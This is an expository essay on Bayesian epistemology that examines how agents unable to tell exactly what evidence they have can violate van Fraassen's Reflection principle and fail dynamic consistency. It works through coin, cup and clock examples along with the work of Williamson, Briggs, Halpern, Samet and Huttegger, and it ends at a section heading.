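# Self-trust and dynamic consistency in agents that cannot fully tell what evidence they have

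## Credences, evidence and failures of access

Bayesian epistemology treats belief as a matter of degree and uses probability theory to study how an agent's degrees of belief should fit together and change as it learns. Part of the field concerns self-trust, which is whether an agent has reason to expect its later opinions to be better than its present ones, and so to leave decisions to its later self. Classical results show that an agent that updates in the standard way does not expect learning to lead it astray, and can make plans confident that it will later want to carry them out. But the proofs assume that the agent can always tell exactly what it has learned. Several philosophers, most prominently Timothy Williamson, have argued that agents with ordinary senses often cannot.

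A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The simplest models start from a finite set of possible worlds, each a full description of how things might be with respect to the subject at hand. A proposition is a set of worlds, and A entails B when every world in A is also in B. The agent's credences in the worlds add up to 1, and its credence in A, written C(A), is the sum of its credences in the worlds in A. An expectation is an average weighted by credence. For example, an agent with credence 1/3 that a ticket pays $30 and 2/3 that it pays nothing expects $10 from it. An agent that is unsure what it will believe tomorrow can form expectations about its own credences in the same way.

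Now suppose that a ball is equally likely to be under any of three cups. An agent that learns that cup 1 is empty drops the worlds in which the ball is there and scales up the rest until they again sum to 1, so cups 2 and 3 go from 1/3 to 1/2 each. This is conditionalization. The new credence in A is the old credence in A given the evidence:

C(A | E) = C(A and E) / C(E)

E in the formula is the agent's total evidence, the strongest proposition it has learned and hence the strongest it may now be certain of. Zendejas Medina (2023) stresses in *Just as Planned* that the rule does not determine what E is. E comes from outside the model, and the rule covers only the step from E to new credences.

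A plan assigns a response to each thing the agent might learn. The response can be an action (take an umbrella if it rains) or a set of credences. An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it judged best beforehand is still the one it judges best when it has to carry it out.

### Evidence as a map

An agent's evidence is a fact about the world, and it varies from one world to another. Let E(w) be the agent's total evidence in world w, meaning the set of worlds that this evidence leaves open. Salow's *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* represents this as a diagram, with an arrow from each world to every world that the evidence there leaves open. Gallow's *Updating for Externalists* (2018) uses an equivalent device from modal logic. The agent has learned A in w, written LA, when E(w) entails A.

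"My total evidence is X" is then also a proposition, the set of worlds w where E(w) = X, and it can differ greatly from X. Suppose an agent has learned nothing about the colour of a wall, but would have learned the colour if the wall had been red. Its evidence is as weak as evidence can be, yet the proposition that this is its total evidence entails that the wall is not red.

Three conditions connect what an agent has learned with the facts about what it has learned.

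| Condition | In words | In symbols | On the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Evidence is true | LA → A | w is in E(w) |
| Positive access | Having evidence is itself evidence | LA → LLA | if v is in E(w), then E(v) entails E(w) |
| Negative access | Lacking evidence is itself evidence | ¬LA → L¬LA | if v is in E(w), then E(w) entails E(v) |

Together, truth, positive access and negative access amount to the evidence forming a partition, a division of the worlds into cells that do not overlap and leave nothing out. Positive and negative access jointly make E(v) equal to E(w) whenever v is in E(w). If two possible pieces of total evidence, E(w) and E(u), share a world v, then E(v) equals both of them, so they are the same proposition. By truth, every world lies in its own evidence, so the cells cover everything. Conversely, if the evidence forms a partition and the agent always learns the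 cell that it is in, then every world in E(w) has E(w) as its evidence, and all three conditions follow. Gallow's more concrete version of the assumption, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, is that if the agent might learn e, there is nothing else consistent with e that it might learn.

The table is a little redundant, because truth and negative access together imply positive access. Suppose that truth and negative access hold and that v is in E(w). Then E(w) entails E(v) by negative access. Since w is in E(w) by truth, w is also in E(v). By negative access at v, E(v) then entails E(w), which is what positive access requires. So, as long as evidence is true, an agent that lacks positive access somewhere also lacks negative access somewhere, but an agent can lack negative access somewhere and still have positive access everywhere.

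Evidence is transparent if it always entails that it is the agent's total evidence. True evidence is transparent exactly when the propositions the agent might learn form a partition. Transparency makes an agent who conditionalizes dynamically consistent. To calculate the expected value of a plan, we take each X that the agent might learn, multiply its credence that X will be its total evidence by the expected value of the planned response given that X is its total evidence, and add the results. The best plan therefore selects, for each X, the response with the highest expected value given that X is the agent's total evidence. If the evidence is transparent, this is the same as the expected value given X, which is what the later self maximizes after conditionalizing on X. The later self therefore prefers the planned response. Without transparency, the later self may maximize a different quantity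 from the one that the plan maximized.

### The red wall and the unmarked clock

Evidence internalism is the view that an agent's evidence is always transparent. Evidence externalism is the view that an agent's total evidence can fail to establish what that total evidence is. Gallow points out that the dispute could be about what is metaphysically possible or about what a rational agent can foresee. He adds that only foreseeable cases matter for updating, because an agent needs no plan for a situation it has already ruled out. He also uses the word "evidence" only for propositions that it has become rational to be certain of. Someone who uses the word for weaker kinds of support can accept or reject the same sentences without taking a side in the dispute.

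Williamson's case against negative access starts from perception. In the good case, an agent looks at a red wall in white light. In the bad case, the wall is white, but a red lamp makes it look just the same. The externalist holds that in the good case the agent learns that the wall is red, because it can see that the wall is red. In the bad case the agent learns only that the wall looks red, since it can't learn something false. If its evidence entailed that it had not learned that the wall is red, it could work out that it was in the bad case, and by hypothesis it can't. So the agent lacks a piece of evidence and has no evidence that it lacks it.

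The motive for accepting such failures of access is to resist scepticism. Salow takes the reasoning seriously, though he ends up rejecting its conclusion. On this reasoning, a person who looks at her hands surely gets evidence that she has hands, while a handless brain in a vat with the same experiences does not. The brain cannot tell that it lacks this evidence, or it could work out that it is a brain in a vat. An internalist can avoid the counterexample by holding that the agent learns the same thing in both cases, namely how the wall looks. Gallow remarks that this threatens to lead to scepticism, because looking at a wall would then never give anyone its colour as evidence. In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das also finds it plausible that evidence can entail substantive propositions about the external world, but he argues that this view and conditionalization together conflict with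 the idea that free information is always worth having.

Salow takes a shorter argument against negative access from Brian Weatherson and thinks it may be the best one. It does not depend on special lighting. Its premises are that rational agents can be wrong about any subject outside epistemology and that only truths can be evidence. So a rational agent may believe some false p and fail to realize that p is not part of its evidence. If negative access were true, the agent's evidence would entail that p was not part of it, and the oversight would look like a failure of rationality. Both premises are disputed. Some internalists hold that an ideally rational agent is never wrong about its own experience, which would exempt at least that subject from the first premise.

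Williamson argues against positive access with the example of a clock. An agent glimpses, from a distance, an unmarked dial with a single hand, and learns only roughly where the hand is. Gallow reduces the argument to three claims that cannot all be true.

1. The strongest thing the agent learns about the hand is that it lies in some interval from a to b, where a is less than b.
2. The agent has evidence that, if the hand is exactly at b, then its evidence does not entail that the hand is no further than b.
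3. Having evidence is itself evidence.

By claim 1, the agent has evidence that the hand is no further than b. By claim 3, it has evidence that it has this evidence. The contrapositive of claim 2 gives it evidence that if it has this evidence, then the hand is not at b. Together, these give it evidence that the hand is not at b. That is stronger than "somewhere from a to b", so claim 1 is false. Leaving the endpoints out of the interval doesn't avoid the contradiction, which also arises for points inside the interval, however close to the boundary.

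Williamson gives up claim 3. Robert Stalnaker and Salow keep positive access and give up claim 2. Following Stalnaker, Salow suggests that the agent's evidence may depend on its best guess about the hand rather than on the hand itself. The same hand position can then produce different guesses on different occasions, and the "margin of error" is the furthest a guess can be from the truth in normal conditions. Guesses take discrete values, and an agent can plausibly tell what it has guessed, so the evidence would again form a partition, with one cell for each guess. Salow acknowledges published criticisms without answering them and calls the idea a promissory note. In *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, McCutcheon (2018) objects to David Christensen and Adam Elga's later use of the clock to argue against a principle of deference to one's own rational credences.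 He argues that both philosophers' versions of the puzzle violate the received view of measurement, on which ideal agents suffer only random error.

### Noticing one's own credences

Internalists have a more general reply, which Gallow illustrates with a game. Bonnie shuffles three cups, one of which hides a ball, and the agent hopes to sneak a look under whichever cup comes closest. It might see the ball, see an empty cup, or get no look at all. It could therefore learn one of seven things, namely that the ball is under a particular cup (three possibilities), that it is not under a particular cup (three more), or nothing. These overlap. If the ball is under cup 3, "not 1" and "not 2" are both true, and the agent might learn either. This overlap would seem to refute internalism, even in a case as ordinary as a peek under a cup.

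The internalist answers that the seven propositions cover everything the agent might learn about the ball, but not what it learns about its own credences. An agent that becomes certain that cup 1 is empty also notices that it has become certain of this, and it is never in that state and the state that goes with "not 2" at the same time. If the description of each world includes the agent's final credences, the three worlds become twelve. These fall into seven groups that don't overlap, one for each set of credences the agent plans to adopt, and the agent's total evidence is the group it is in.

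In this game, the extra evidence changes the agent's credences about its own update but not about where the ball is. Gallow supposes that the agent thinks all seven updates equally likely beforehand. If it learns only that cup 1 is empty and conditionalizes on that, its credences in cups 2 and 3 rise to 1/2 each. But its credence that it has just updated on "not 1" is only 6/28, no higher than its credence that it has become certain of cup 2. If it also notices its new state, all of its credence moves to the worlds in which it updated on "not 1", and its credences in cups 2 and 3 stay at 1/2 each.

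Gallow expects most externalists to grant some introspection in a case this simple and to look for failures in messier ones. In a dialogue in *Updating Without Evidence* (Isaacs and Russell 2022), a speaker is waiting in a café for an old friend. Seeing the friend would make the speaker certain, whereas seeing a stranger who looks similar produces only an ambiguous feeling. The speaker has tried to infer from the ambiguous feeling that the person is a stranger, but reports that it is then ambiguous whether the feeling was ambiguous, and so on at each higher level. Salow thinks that in the versions of such a case where the inference seems illegitimate, the person does not know in advance that she will recognize her friend, so a vague sense of familiarity leaves both possibilities open. If the case specifies that she would certainly recognize her friend, he thinks "she only looks vaguely like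 her, so it isn't her" is perfectly good reasoning.

### Evidence, credences and the plan

The introspective reply requires the agent to know what its credences are and that they are the ones its plan assigns to its evidence. These conditions are enough for an agent that knows its plan to work out what it learned. If it started with some credence in every world, conditionalizing makes it certain of its total evidence and of nothing stronger, so different total evidence leads to different credences.

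It follows that an agent that knows its plan but cannot tell what its evidence is must also be unsure what its credences are, or unsure whether it followed the plan. An introspective agent does not have the first kind of doubt. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst 2024) defines an agent as introspective if, whenever its credence in a proposition is t, it is certain that its credence is t. The second kind of doubt is about execution error, which occurs when an agent adopts credences other than those the plan assigns to its evidence.

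Descriptions of the red wall case often leave open whether the agent makes an execution error or fails to notice its own state of belief. Schwarz considers both possibilities in *Evidential externalism and evidence of irrationality*. In the first, nothing in the agent's head responds to the difference between the good case and the bad case, so it has the same beliefs in both. If it is certain in the good case that the wall is red, as its evidence warrants, then it makes an execution error in the bad case, where it is just as certain but its evidence does not warrant it. In the second, the agent is certain in the good case and unsure about the colour in the bad case, as planned. It must then fail to notice that it is unsure, since an agent that knew it was rational and unsure could infer that the wall was white. Schwarz finds the first possibility more natural and thinks there is a strong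 but inconclusive argument for describing all externalist cases that way. If he is right, an agent that is ideally rational, and knows it, never faces such a case, and the norms for updating in these cases are norms for fallible agents.

Execution errors are harder to avoid in the clock case. Isaacs and Russell consider an agent whose reading of the dial may be off by one step, so that at n − 1 or n + 1 it might do what a rule prescribes for position n. To be sure of following a rule, the agent would need one that prescribes the same credences at all three positions, hence at the positions next to those, and so on all the way round. Only a rule that ignores the clock does this. Conditionalization on one's evidence is a definite function of where the hand is, but the agent still can't count on carrying it out. In their model, an agent that plans to conditionalize is equally likely to adopt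 the credences meant for the true position, the one before it or the one after it.

### COIN, CUPS and CLOCK

Three small examples isolate these failures. Evidence is true in all of them.

| Example | Credences before | What the agent learns | Credences after conditionalizing | Broken condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIN | Heads 1/2, tails 1/2 | "Heads" if heads; nothing if tails | Heads at 1 if heads; heads at 1/2 if tails | Negative access |
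| CUPS | Ball under cup 1, 2 or 3: 1/3 each | "Not 1" or "not 3" | Cup 2 at 1/2 either way | Positive and negative access |
| CLOCK | Each of 60 positions: 1/60 | Hand within one minute of its true position n | n − 1, n and n + 1 at 1/3 each | Positive and negative access |

COIN comes from Zollman and Dorst. The agent knows in advance, and goes on knowing, that it will be certain of heads if the coin lands heads and will stay at 1/2 if it lands tails. After tails it has not learned "heads", but its evidence leaves open the world in which it has, so negative access fails. Positive access survives, because an agent that is certain of heads can infer that it has learned "heads". After tails, the agent cannot reason that it is unsure and that the coin must therefore have landed tails, because it isn't sure that it is unsure. It gives credence 1/2 to a world in which the coin landed heads and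 it is certain of heads, and so credence 1/2 to being certain. COIN involves no execution error, since the agent has the planned credences in both worlds, but after tails it does not know which ones it has. Isaacs and Russell's café case has the same pattern of evidence, but a different failure produces it. Their speaker guesses when faced with a stranger, and half the time ends up wrongly certain that it is the friend.

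In CUPS, which Gallow builds from his shuffling game, the agent has guessed cup 2, and Bonnie will reveal an empty cup from the other two. If the ball is under cup 1, the agent learns "not 3", and if it is under cup 3, the agent learns "not 1". If the ball is under cup 2, the agent may learn either, so the map needs two worlds for that case, with credence 1/6 each. Suppose the ball is under cup 3. The agent learns "not 1", which leaves open a world where the ball is under cup 2 and the agent's total evidence is "not 3". So the agent has evidence that cup 1 is empty but no evidence that it has this evidence, and positive access fails. It also lacks evidence that cup 3 is empty and has no evidence that it lacks this evidence, so negative access fails too.

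An ordinary contestant, as in the Monty Hall problem, sees which cup Bonnie lifts, so she knows what she has learned. Given that her total evidence is "not 1", the probability that the ball is under cup 2 is 1/6 out of 1/2, so it stays at 1/3. The agent in CUPS, by contrast, can use only the fact that cup 1 is empty. Gallow's full version also includes execution errors, with a credence of 1/6 that the agent will update on "not 3" when it has learned "not 1", or the reverse. These errors occur only when the ball is under cup 2, where both propositions are true.

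Gallow finds it implausible for an externalist to deny that CUPS ever arises. In the peeking game, the externalist already allows that any of the seven propositions might be the agent's total evidence. If a trustworthy friend tells the agent that Bonnie will show neither the ball nor what is under cup 2, the agent is in CUPS, and it is hard to see how the friend's remark could have given the agent new insight into its own credences.

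A single bet is enough to make the agent in CUPS dynamically inconsistent. Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the ball is under cup 2. Beforehand, the agent values the ticket at 33 cents, so its best plan is to decline the ticket, whatever it learns. Afterwards, whatever it has learned, it values the ticket at 50 cents and buys it.

CLOCK is Salow's discrete version of the glimpse at the dial. With the hand at 53, the agent learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54; with the hand at 52, it would have learned that it is at 51, 52 or 53. Each position gives the agent different evidence, so an agent that knew the set-up and could tell what its evidence was would know exactly where the hand was pointing, which its eyesight does not allow. Salow grants that the sharp cut-off is unrealistic, since real evidence would presumably favour positions close to the true one. But the idealization makes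 the failure of access easy to measure. With the hand at 53, the agent's evidence makes it certain that the hand is at 52, 53 or 54. Its evidence would entail this only if the hand were at 53, and its credence in that is 1/3. So the agent has credence 2/3 that its evidence does not entail something it is certain of, although the evidence does entail it.

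## Predicting one's own later credences

The agent in CUPS has credence 1/3 in cup 2, but knows that its credence will soon be 1/2, whatever it learns. This violates Reflection, a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 to connect what an agent believes now with what it thinks it will believe later. Reflection takes two forms, where C stands for the agent's present credences and C′ for its credences at some later time.

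- **Expectation form:** C(A) = Σ r × C(C′(A) = r), where the sum runs over every value r that the later credence in A might take.
- **Conditional form:** C(A | C′(A) = r) = r, for every r that the agent thinks possible.

Suppose an agent thinks its later credence in rain is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. By the expectation form, its credence now should be 0.4. By the conditional form, if it learned only that its later credence would be 0.6, it should move to 0.6 now.

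The conditional form entails the expectation form. By the law of total probability, C(A) is the sum of C(A | C′(A) = r) × C(C′(A) = r) over all r, and the conditional form lets us replace the first factor with r, which makes the sum the expected value of C′(A). The converse fails, and CLOCK is a counterexample. The agent's credence that the hand is at 53 or 54 is now 1/30. After a glimpse it will be 2/3 if the hand is at either of those positions, 1/3 if the hand is at 52 or 55, and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is also 1/30. The expectation form holds for every other proposition about the hand too. But the later credence will be 2/3 only if the hand is at 53 or 54, so the agent's current credence that the hand is there, conditional on the later credence being 2/3, should be 1, while the conditional form requires 2/3.

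Spohn (2023) reads Reflection as advice to treat one's later opinion as that of an expert, which is plausible when the later self has gathered evidence and is better informed. Van Fraassen defended Reflection by arguing that anyone who violates it is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that are individually acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Rescorla (2016) notes in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that some philosophers find Reflection so implausible that they conclude the argument is flawed.

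### Deriving Reflection from conditionalization

Reflection also follows from conditionalization if the agent is certain that the propositions it might learn form a partition, that whatever it learns will be true, and that it will conditionalize. It must also know its own present conditional credences. Let E₁, ..., Eₙ be the propositions that might be its total evidence, and let Tᵢ be the proposition that its total evidence is Eᵢ.

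1. The expected later credence in A is the sum of C(Tᵢ) × xᵢ, where xᵢ is the credence in A that the agent expects to have if its total evidence is Eᵢ.
2. The agent is certain that it will conditionalize, so it expects xᵢ to be its present credence in A given Eᵢ. It also knows what that credence is. The sum is therefore C(Tᵢ) × C(A | Eᵢ), added up over all i.
3. Since evidence is true, Tᵢ entails Eᵢ. Since the evidence forms a partition, Eᵢ also entails Tᵢ: if Eᵢ is true, its rivals are false, and the agent can't have learned any of them. So C(Tᵢ) = C(Eᵢ), and the sum becomes C(Eᵢ) × C(A | Eᵢ).
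4. By the definition of conditional credence, each term is C(A and Eᵢ).
5. The cells of a partition do not overlap and leave nothing out, so these terms add up to C(A).

The conditional form also holds. The worlds where the later credence in A is r make up whole cells of the partition, and C(A | Eᵢ) is r for each of these cells. The agent's credence in A given that its later credence in A will be r is an average of these values, so it is also r.

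### When the evidence overlaps

COIN satisfies every premise except the partition. The agent will learn either "heads" or nothing, and learning nothing amounts to learning a trivial proposition that is true in both worlds. Since it will end up at 1 or at 1/2, its expected later credence in heads is

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4,

although the present credence is 1/2. The derivation breaks at step 3. The agent's credence that it will learn nothing is 1/2, but its credence in the trivial proposition is 1. Swapping one for the other would count the heads world twice and turn the 3/4 into 1. The conditional form fails as well. Given that its later credence in heads will be 1/2, the agent should be certain of tails.

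In CUPS, the agent is equally likely to learn "not 1" or "not 3", and either way its credence in cup 2 will be 1/2. The expected later credence is

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2,

against a present credence of 1/3. Here the agent violates even a weaker principle that van Fraassen proposed in 1995. Halpern (2018), in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, calls it the Generalized Reflection Principle and states it as the requirement that present credence lie somewhere between the lowest and the highest credence the agent might later have. COIN meets this condition, because 1/2 is one of the possible later credences. In CUPS the only possible later credence is 1/2, and the agent isn't there yet.

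Neither agent forgets anything, and both update by conditionalization. If evidence can have these structures, an agent can be certain that it will update only by conditionalizing on truths and still expect its credence to shift in a direction it knows in advance.

### Doubts about one's later self

The remaining premises concern the agent's opinion of itself. Van Fraassen argued in 1995 that any agent who conditionalizes must satisfy Reflection. Jonathan Weisberg replied in 2007 that the argument conflates two things, which Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, describes as the opinions an agent might actually arrive at and the opinions it thinks it might arrive at. Conditionalization constrains the first, and Reflection concerns the second. An agent that always conditionalizes may still suspect that it won't, and this suspicion will affect what it expects its later credences to be.

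Ignorance of one's own conditional credences has a similar effect. Suppose an agent has credence 1/2 in E, 0.8 in A given E and 0.2 in A given not-E, so its credence in A is 0.5. It will learn whether E is true and conditionalize, but it mistakenly thinks that its credence in A given E is 0.6. It therefore expects its later credence in A to be 1/2 × 0.6 + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which violates Reflection. Only this mistake causes the violation, since the agent's actual later credence will be 0.8 or 0.2, and these average 0.5, as van Fraassen's argument implies.

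Most of the well-known counterexamples to Reflection involve an agent with good reason to doubt its later credences. In David Christensen's example, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she is about to take LSQ shouldn't become 99% confident now that she can fly. In William Talbott's example, a person eating spaghetti knows that she will eventually forget this dinner and have to rely on knowing that she eats spaghetti on one evening in ten. Her later credence that she ate spaghetti tonight will be 0.1, but that gives her no reason to doubt now that she is eating it.

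Briggs responds by adding the missing premises to the principle. Qualified Reflection applies the conditional form only to an agent that is certain that it will conditionalize and that it will become certain only of truths. Briggs derives this from the probability axioms, assuming also that the agent knows its own conditional credences, that its possible evidence forms a partition, and that it can reasonably be certain that conditionalization is the right way to update. The principle then doesn't apply to the LSQ case. If the drug makes people overrate their evidence, they don't conditionalize, and if it plants false evidence, they become certain of something false.

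Hardly anyone is certain of never making such errors, so Briggs adds a version for everyone else. Distorted Reflection is the equation

C(A | C′(A) = r) = r − D,

where D is the amount by which the agent expects r to exceed the credence that its evidence will really support, given that it ends up at r. One example uses Patrick Maher's case of Persi, an extremely persuasive magician. The agent is 90% certain that Persi knows how a fair coin landed, and knows that if Persi reports heads it will come away certain of heads. Allowing for lucky guesses, a report of heads actually supports a credence of 0.95. So D is 0.05, and given that it will be certain of heads, the agent should now have credence 0.95. The answer is the same if Persi talks faster when he is guessing and the agent will fail to take this into account. It then expects a large error (0.5) on a tenth of the occasions when it becomes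 certain, instead of a small one every time.

The correction can also be very large. In one version of the LSQ case, only hearing a voice from heaven could justify 99% confidence in being able to fly, and the drug makes people believe that they have heard it. The agent's credence that it will hear the voice is 0.001, and its credence that it can fly, without the voice, is also 0.001. If it thinks it is 50% likely to take the drug, then its credence that it can fly, given that it will end up 99% confident, should be only about 0.003. If it thinks taking the drug is as improbable as hearing the voice, that credence should be about 0.5.

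Distorted Reflection rules out no coherent credences, because D equals r minus C(A | C′(A) = r). Briggs compares it to Bayes's theorem, which also follows from the probability axioms and is useful because it breaks a difficult quantity into easier ones. D can be close to zero even when an agent has no confidence in its later judgement, if the agent expects to overrate its evidence as often as it underrates it. Such an agent may satisfy Reflection, but Briggs calls this a lucky coincidence.

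These repairs do not help with CUPS, where the agent is certain that it will conditionalize and that its evidence will be true. If we calculate D with "not 1" and "not 3" as the possible evidence, D is 0, because each supports a credence of exactly 1/2 in cup 2, and the equation yields 1/2 instead of 1/3. Briggs's assumption that the evidence forms a partition excludes this case. Reflection can fail either because an agent expects to err or because it cannot tell what it has learned, and Briggs's correction deals only with the first problem.

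Luc Bovens's example of a small-town scientist is harder to classify. The scientist believes she has made a breakthrough, but knows that most people in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and are right to. Briggs holds that if the scientist expects to respond correctly to true and non-misleading evidence, she should lower her credence already, though many would say she should stand by her hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. Briggs's view is hard to dispute, because if all the derivation's premises hold and the scientist is nearly certain that she will come to doubt the hypothesis, she can't coherently be confident of it now.

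Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, amends the principle differently for an agent that expects to forget. The agent should believe what it expects its later self would believe if that later self also had any evidence the agent has now but will have lost by then. The diner's later self would also be confident about the spaghetti if told about it.

### Losing track of time

Even an agent that forgets nothing may not know what time it is. Halpern models this with complete histories, each describing one way a situation might unfold. The agent can't rule out any moment, in any history, at which it would be in its current internal state. Its credence in a history is then its original credence in that history, conditional on the actual history containing at least one such moment.

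Halpern proves that if the agent never forgets, its present credences are a weighted average of the credences it might have at any given later time, whether or not it has access to a clock. If it has a clock, the weights are the probabilities of getting the various pieces of evidence, which gives the expectation form, but without a clock the weights can differ from those probabilities.

He illustrates this with a puzzle that Frank Arntzenius credits to John Collins. A prisoner has two clocks, A and B. At the start, A reads 6 pm and B reads 7 pm, and the prisoner thinks each is equally likely to be correct. A fair coin decides whether the lights go out at midnight (heads) or stay on (tails). The relevant moment is when it is really 11:30 pm.

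- If A is correct, the clocks read 11:30 and 12:30 and the light is on. The prisoner can rule out only the history in which B is correct and the coin landed heads, because the light would then already be off. Three equally likely histories remain, and one of them has heads, so the credence in heads is 1/3.
- If B is correct, the clocks read 10:30 and 11:30 and the light is on. This rules out nothing, and the credence in heads is 1/2.

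The prisoner's expected credence in heads at 11:30 is therefore 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12, while the present credence is 1/2. The present credence is a weighted average of 1/3 and 1/2 only if all the weight is on 1/2. COIN has the same structure. One possible piece of evidence rules out nothing and the other rules out some possibilities, so all the weight has to go on the first.

The conditional form fails here. If the prisoner's credence at 11:30 that B is correct will be 1/3, then A must be correct, so his present credence in B given this fact is 0 rather than 1/3. Arntzenius took this to mean that the prisoner doesn't trust his later beliefs. Halpern answers that the prisoner should trust every later belief he is aware of, but can't tell which of them he will have at 11:30. A small change to the story supports Halpern. Suppose the prisoner knows that A gives the true time, but not whether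 the jailer will go by A or by B. At 11:30 the light will be on with probability 3/4, in which case his credence in heads will be 1/3, or off with probability 1/4, in which case it will be 1. His expected credence in heads is therefore 1/2, as the expectation form requires.

Forgetting is a more serious problem, because it can leave an agent with a current credence that no weighted average of its possible later credences can match. Suppose an agent has just seen a coin land heads and knows that in a year it will remember only that someone tossed the coin. Its credence in heads is 1 now, but it knows that its later credence will be 1/2, so any weighted average of its possible later credences is also 1/2.

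Halpern's theorem also depends on how the agent divides its credence among moments it can't tell apart. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a sleeper once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget each waking. Halpern's method keeps her credence in heads at 1/2 when she wakes. A rival method, which generalizes Elga's solution, gives each possible waking the full credence of its history and then rescales. Her credence in heads then drops from 1/2 to 1/3 whatever happens, which violates even the generalized principle. Halpern counts this in favour of his own method, but the argument will persuade only someone who already thinks that Reflection should apply to an agent that doesn't know what day it is.

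### Reflection on present credences

If we set the later time to now, Reflection becomes a principle about an agent's opinion of its own current credences. An introspective agent is certain of those credences, so it satisfies the principle trivially. An agent unsure of its credence in A might seem able to satisfy it too, as long as its actual credence is the average of the values it thinks possible. Brian Skyrms and Richard Jeffrey both endorsed this averaging condition but rejected the requirement that agents be certain of their own credences.

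A theorem credited to the economist Dov Samet and others makes that position very hard to defend. In *On the Triviality of High-Order Probabilistic Beliefs*, Samet (1997) proves that the averaging condition and the conditional form are equivalent for an agent's current credences, and that an agent that satisfies them in every world must be certain that it is introspective.

Samet's proof treats the agent's credences as a random walk that moves from world w to world v with probability equal to the agent's credence in v when the agent is in w. Averaging requires the agent's credences in each world to be a stationary distribution of this walk, meaning that a further step leaves them unchanged. A stationary distribution gives no weight to worlds that the walk might leave and never return to. The remaining worlds fall into groups that the walk never leaves once it enters them, and each group has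 exactly one stationary distribution. The agent therefore has the same credences throughout a group and is certain that it is in that group, which makes it introspective there. Since it gives all its credence to worlds in such groups, it is certain that it is introspective.

The agent can still be wrong about its own credences. Suppose that in worlds a and b it is certain which world it is in, and that in world c it divides its credence equally between a and b. In c, its credence in a is 1/2, but it is certain that its credence in a is either 1 or 0. It considers these equally likely, so its expected credence in a is 1/2 and the condition holds. The mistake is possible only because the agent has ruled out the world it is actually in. If it never does that, as when it starts with some credence in every world and conditionalizes on true evidence, satisfying Reflection towards its current credences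 makes it fully introspective.

COIN is a simple case of the conflict. After tails, the agent's credence in heads is 1/2. But it has credence 1/2 that it is certain of heads and credence 1/2 that its credence in heads is 1/2, so its estimate of its current credence in heads is 3/4. Before the toss, one could blame the mismatch on the unusual way the evidence would arrive, but after the toss, the agent's current credence differs from its own best estimate of that credence.

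### Conditioning in a larger space

An agent's credences sometimes change even though it cannot formulate a proposition that captures what it learned. Seeing a piece of furniture in a dim room, for instance, may make some colours more probable without making any of them certain. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, asks when such a change could still be represented as conditionalization. He extends a 1982 result by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell.

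Suppose an agent has prior credences P and will move to one of the posteriors P₁, ..., Pₙ. Huttegger looks for a larger space that preserves the prior probabilities of the original worlds and contains a partition such that conditioning on its cells produces the posteriors. He proves that such a space exists exactly when there are weights B₁, ..., Bₙ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, for which

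P(w) = B₁P₁(w) + ... + BₙPₙ(w) for every world w.

If the space exists, the probabilities of the cells serve as the weights. Conversely, if such weights Bᵢ exist, we can split each world w into n copies and give the i-th copy the probability BᵢPᵢ(w). The copies of w then add up to P(w), and conditioning on the set of all i-th copies gives Pᵢ.

The condition generalizes the expectation form of Reflection, because the weights don't have to be the agent's credences about what it will believe. The weights equal those credences if each possible posterior assigns probability 1 to being the agent's actual posterior.

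CUPS fails the test because both posteriors give cup 2 a credence of 1/2, so no mixture of them gives it 1/3. Each posterior would pass on its own, as the result of conditioning on "not 1" or on "not 3", but the two can't be represented together. COIN passes only technically, with weight 1 on learning nothing and weight 0 on becoming certain of heads. The theorem ignores posteriors with weight 0, so the larger space needn't represent the one case in which the agent learns something.

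CLOCK passes Huttegger's condition with a weight of 1/60 on each of its posteriors. The larger space has a natural interpretation based on Stalnaker's idea that the agent's evidence depends on its best guess about the hand. Each cell is a guess, and the hand is equally likely to be at the guessed position or at either of its neighbours. In that space, the agent can have any of three posteriors when the hand is at 53, whereas in CLOCK it always has the same one. Huttegger's condition concerns only which posteriors are possible, not which one the agent will have in each world.

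For this reason, even absurd updates can satisfy the condition. In an example Huttegger adapts from Kevin Dorst, there are two worlds, and in each the agent ends up with credence 9/10 that it is in the other. If it starts with credence 1/2 in each, its prior is the average of its posteriors. Huttegger therefore treats the condition as at most necessary for a change of credence to count as rational learning. He argues that a change that fails the condition can't come from learning which cell of a partition is true, and so is irrational, at least to a first approximation.

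By that standard the agent in CUPS hasn't rationally learned from its evidence. Huttegger is inclined to doubt that cases with overlapping evidence are genuine learning situations. He points out that the outcomes of scientific experiments usually do form a partition, though he doesn't consider his reasons decisive. An externalist can reply that the agent in CUPS has plainly learned that a certain cup is empty, and that insisting on a partition in the larger space assumes what externalists deny. A more conciliatory externalist could grant that the evidence is genuine and blame the agent's way of responding to it.

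## Choosing an update rule when evidence is not transparent

If conditionalization is the problem in CUPS, the agent needs a different rule, and we need a way to compare the candidates. One approach, accuracy-first epistemology, ranks rules by how close to the truth the agent can expect its credences to be after updating. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace used this standard in 2006 to argue for conditionalization, but when the possible bodies of evidence overlap, the same reasoning favours another rule.

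### Scoring credences

An accuracy measure gives a set of credences a score in each possible world. A common choice is the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the proposition's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). A lower score means greater accuracy. For example, a credence of 0.8 in rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't.

The argument for conditionalization requires a strictly proper measure, one by which every probability function expects itself to score better than any alternative. The Brier score qualifies. If the probability of A is p and the agent's credence in A is x, the expected score is

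p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when x equals p. If we didn't square the differences, an agent with credence 2/3 in A would get the best expected score by jumping to certainty. It would then have a reason to change its mind without any new evidence.

### Where the argument needs a partition

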